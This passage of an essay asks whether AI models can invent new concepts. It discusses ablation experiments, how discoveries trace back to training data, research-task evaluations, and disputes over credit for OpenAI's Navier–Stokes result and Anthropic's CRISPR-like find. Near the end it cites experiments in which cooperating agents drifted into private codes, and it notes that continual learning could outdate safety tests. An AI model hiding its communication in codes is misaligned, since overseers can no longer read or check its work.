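The new proofs bear only indirectly on these arguments, because Zahavy ties the need for physical simulation to the physical sciences, and *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* does not claim that its condition applies unchanged to mathematics. But Zahavy also says that the jump is necessary in every discipline. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed such a jump, a model without a body made it, perhaps with Alpöge's help.

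It is hard to tell from the outside whether the Riemann proof needed a new framework. Its first version ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians can sometimes settle an old question with known tools, but sometimes they have to invent new ones, as Évariste Galois did around 1830, when he used what we now call groups to explain why some equations have no solution by radicals. A framework belongs in category C if other people go on to use it, and there has been no time for that since the proof was released in November 2026.

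*Quantifying the mathocalypse* found no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, a claim often used to play down its results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Descriptions of how the models work still suggest that they rely heavily on existing ideas. Scientific American reported that in the second round of First Proof, a contest with unpublished research problems that ran until June 2026, the models were good at finding obscure references and at trying well-worn techniques for longer than a person would. One model carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

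All of this is compatible with Byrnes's prediction, since the models had number theory and analysis in their weights from the start. The length of the proofs is some evidence against the strongest version of it, because a team of agents that writes millions of lines has to define new objects and use those definitions correctly days later, with no change to its weights. Those objects may be slight variations on familiar ones, though. To find out, a mathematician could pick the least familiar definitions in the proofs, give them to a fresh copy of the model with a short explanation, and set it new problems about them.

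### Facts seen once in training

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses an old statistical estimate to connect a model's discoveries to its training data. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 100 of them belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has about a 10% chance (100/1,000) of belonging to a new species. Similarly, a model should learn to give more probability to statements it hasn't seen if many facts appear exactly once in its training data. Some of those statements will be discoveries and the rest will be false.

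Let μ be the share of training examples that occur only once. Suppose that each plausible unseen statement has a chance of being true between α and β, and that a share ρ of the model's new statements are not even plausible. For a large training set and a model whose probabilities match real frequencies, the expected share of discoveries in the output lies between

α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ.

With invented values of μ = 0.3, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the range is 1.5% to 15%. Because α and β are hard to estimate, the formula is more informative about the direction of the effect than its size.

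The experiments support that direction. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two existing models, of 20 and 12 billion parameters, on 10,000 known materials, and varied the share whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. Models trained with more of these one-off combinations identified more of the materials that were later added to a public database. The same happened in a second task, about changes to DNA sequences. The effect remained when the number of different combinations was fixed at 5,000, so variety alone doesn't explain it. On unseen materials from the original database, false proposals increased along with correct ones.

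These are small discoveries. Somebody had already decided that the elements were worth combining, and the prompt named them, gave the desired properties and described the crystal structure with its composition removed. The model only had to find the proportions. For iron and oxygen, it might have to choose between Fe₂O₃ and Fe₃O₄.

Models trained on the DNA task alone identified far fewer new materials, however many one-off examples the DNA data contained. This suggests that a model needs training in the field itself, as Byrnes would expect, although nobody tried supplying the materials data in context. Repeating the second stage of training three or five times removed the benefit of one-off examples. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some text to replace what their filter had removed. If a field-ablation team did the same, the repetition, rather than the missing field, might make its model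 less inventive. The control with random text removed should therefore repeat just as much text.

### Research tasks with every concept available

Current models also fall short on ordinary research work in fields they know well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. On every task, all six fell below the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

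Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, ran something close to a rediscovery test. They asked models to find a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even with thousands of dollars of computing time. Self-teaching and learning from mistakes are both old ideas in machine learning, so a missing concept is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The test covered only one technique, and the models might have done better on another.

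Reusing old ideas may be a habit the models acquired in training. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* argues that developers train models towards the consensus of a field, which leaves the models little inclination to pursue an idea that looks wrong to most experts. An evaluator could check this by forbidding the familiar approach in the prompt. If a model then produced something new, it would already have had the ability to do so.

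The scores are also rising quickly. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65%. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%.

### Two disputes over credit

Two disputes from the autumn of 2026 show how far ablation could help determine whether an AI made a discovery independently.

On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model.

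If OpenAI retrained the model, at enormous cost, without any text related to the method, and the agents found the same solution, this would show that the model could find it without Buckmaster's idea. But the dispute is about what happened in September, and a student who could have solved an exam question alone may still have copied the answer. A failure would also settle little, since a search of this size might succeed one week and fail the next.

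Retraining would also miss the route Buckmaster describes, in which people hear of a promising method and point the agents towards it. Picking one method out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ is 1,024), less than a single token can carry. Filtering the training data can't remove such a hint from a prompt. Dated messages, prompts and access logs would be much better evidence.

The other dispute concerns an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had found it by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with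 Claude. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and thinks a more likely explanation is that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

A rerun would be more useful here, because the evidence is in databases that others can search. An outside team could use a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen group first discussed its work with Claude. People who knew nothing about the enzymes would write the instructions, and the team would count how often the agents reported the system. A high rate would make an independent discovery quite plausible, and a low rate would strengthen Mestre's suspicion about human guidance. Neither result would prove what happened in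 the original search.

### What each outcome would imply

If the ablated models could extend a textbook almost as well as their twin, a company could run a long research programme on a single frozen model, with each group of agents writing up its concepts for the next. This would help oversight in some ways, because the new knowledge would be in documents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But safety testers would have to examine the model together with its notes, since certain notes might make an otherwise harmless model dangerous. The notes might also become unreadable. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* cites experiments in which cooperating agents drifted from ordinary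 language towards private codes.

A textbook's author, however, has already decided which concepts to define and in what order, and much of the work of founding a field goes into those decisions. A model that succeeded from raw evidence alone would have made those decisions itself. That would be the best sign that AI could open up a new field without people, but it would also make human review harder. The experimenters could give the model's write-up to both the students and the fresh copy. If the copy could use it and the students couldn't, people would no longer be able to check such work just by reading it.

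If the model succeeded only after training on the textbook, that would support Byrnes. Research would then have to alternate between working with fixed weights and training on the results. One commenter under his post imagines models that learn through long contexts for a few months before a new training run adds what they found to the weights. Overseers would have a natural point for testing each new version. Continuous small updates would remove that point, and a safety test might no longer describe the model a few days later. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that much alignment research assumes frozen weights, and that learning in the weights may be closer than most people think. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes a prediction by Sholto Douglas of Anthropic that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

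Byrnes also thinks a closed group of language models can't invent useful concepts and then train them into their own weights. This outcome wouldn't test that claim, because the concepts in the experiment come from a textbook that people wrote. To test it, the team would need to train a copy on what the ablated model wrote from raw evidence, see whether the copy could go further, and repeat the cycle several times.

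The models might also fail under every condition, perhaps because one book is too little. Such a failure would be no reason to relax about automated AI research, which could still make a lot of progress using concepts already in the weights. It would suggest a division of labour like the one Terence Tao has described (quoted in Willison, 2026), where people do the creative parts of mathematics and AI does most of the technical work.

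### From small models to large ones

Any ablated model that a research group can afford will be far smaller than the models behind the proofs of 2026. A success would probably carry over to larger models, which usually learn at least as well from context. A failure is much harder to extrapolate. The best systems on ARC-AGI-3 went from scoring under 1% to solving most of the games within eight months, so a 30-billion-parameter model's failure might be weak evidence about the following year's best systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

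If Byrnes is right that the number of layers limits how many new concepts a model can stack on top of one another, larger models should improve slowly at this even as they improve quickly at other tasks, because developers have added parameters much faster than layers. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 (175 billion versus 1.5 billion) but only twice as many layers (96 versus 48). Training three ablated models of different sizes would give a first idea of the trend, and the smaller two would add little to the cost.

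### Rediscovering and choosing what to study

Every proposed test uses a discovery that worked, so a model could score well by overturning theories and would never lose marks for overturning a good one. Einstein's trust in a principle over the data looks like the right method because general relativity turned out to be true. He spent his last decades following similar instincts towards a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one. Belief in Vulcan looks foolish now, but the same reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846, after Uranus strayed from its predicted path.

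Experimenters can correct for part of this with decoys. Of fifty sets of tables, perhaps ten would follow an unfamiliar law, twenty would follow a familiar law but include readings from one faulty instrument, and twenty would contain only noise. The model would have to classify each set before proposing any law, and would lose points for proposing a new law where none was needed.

Even then, someone else has chosen the tables. A working scientist decides which measurements to make and which problem to spend the next five years on, usually without knowing whether an answer exists. To test this, an experimenter could give a vintage model the scientific journals up to its cutoff and a budget for ten projects, then have historians judge its choices by what those lines of work led to. The model could be compared with scientists of the period, who chose their projects from much the same literature,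 though most of those projects are now forgotten.
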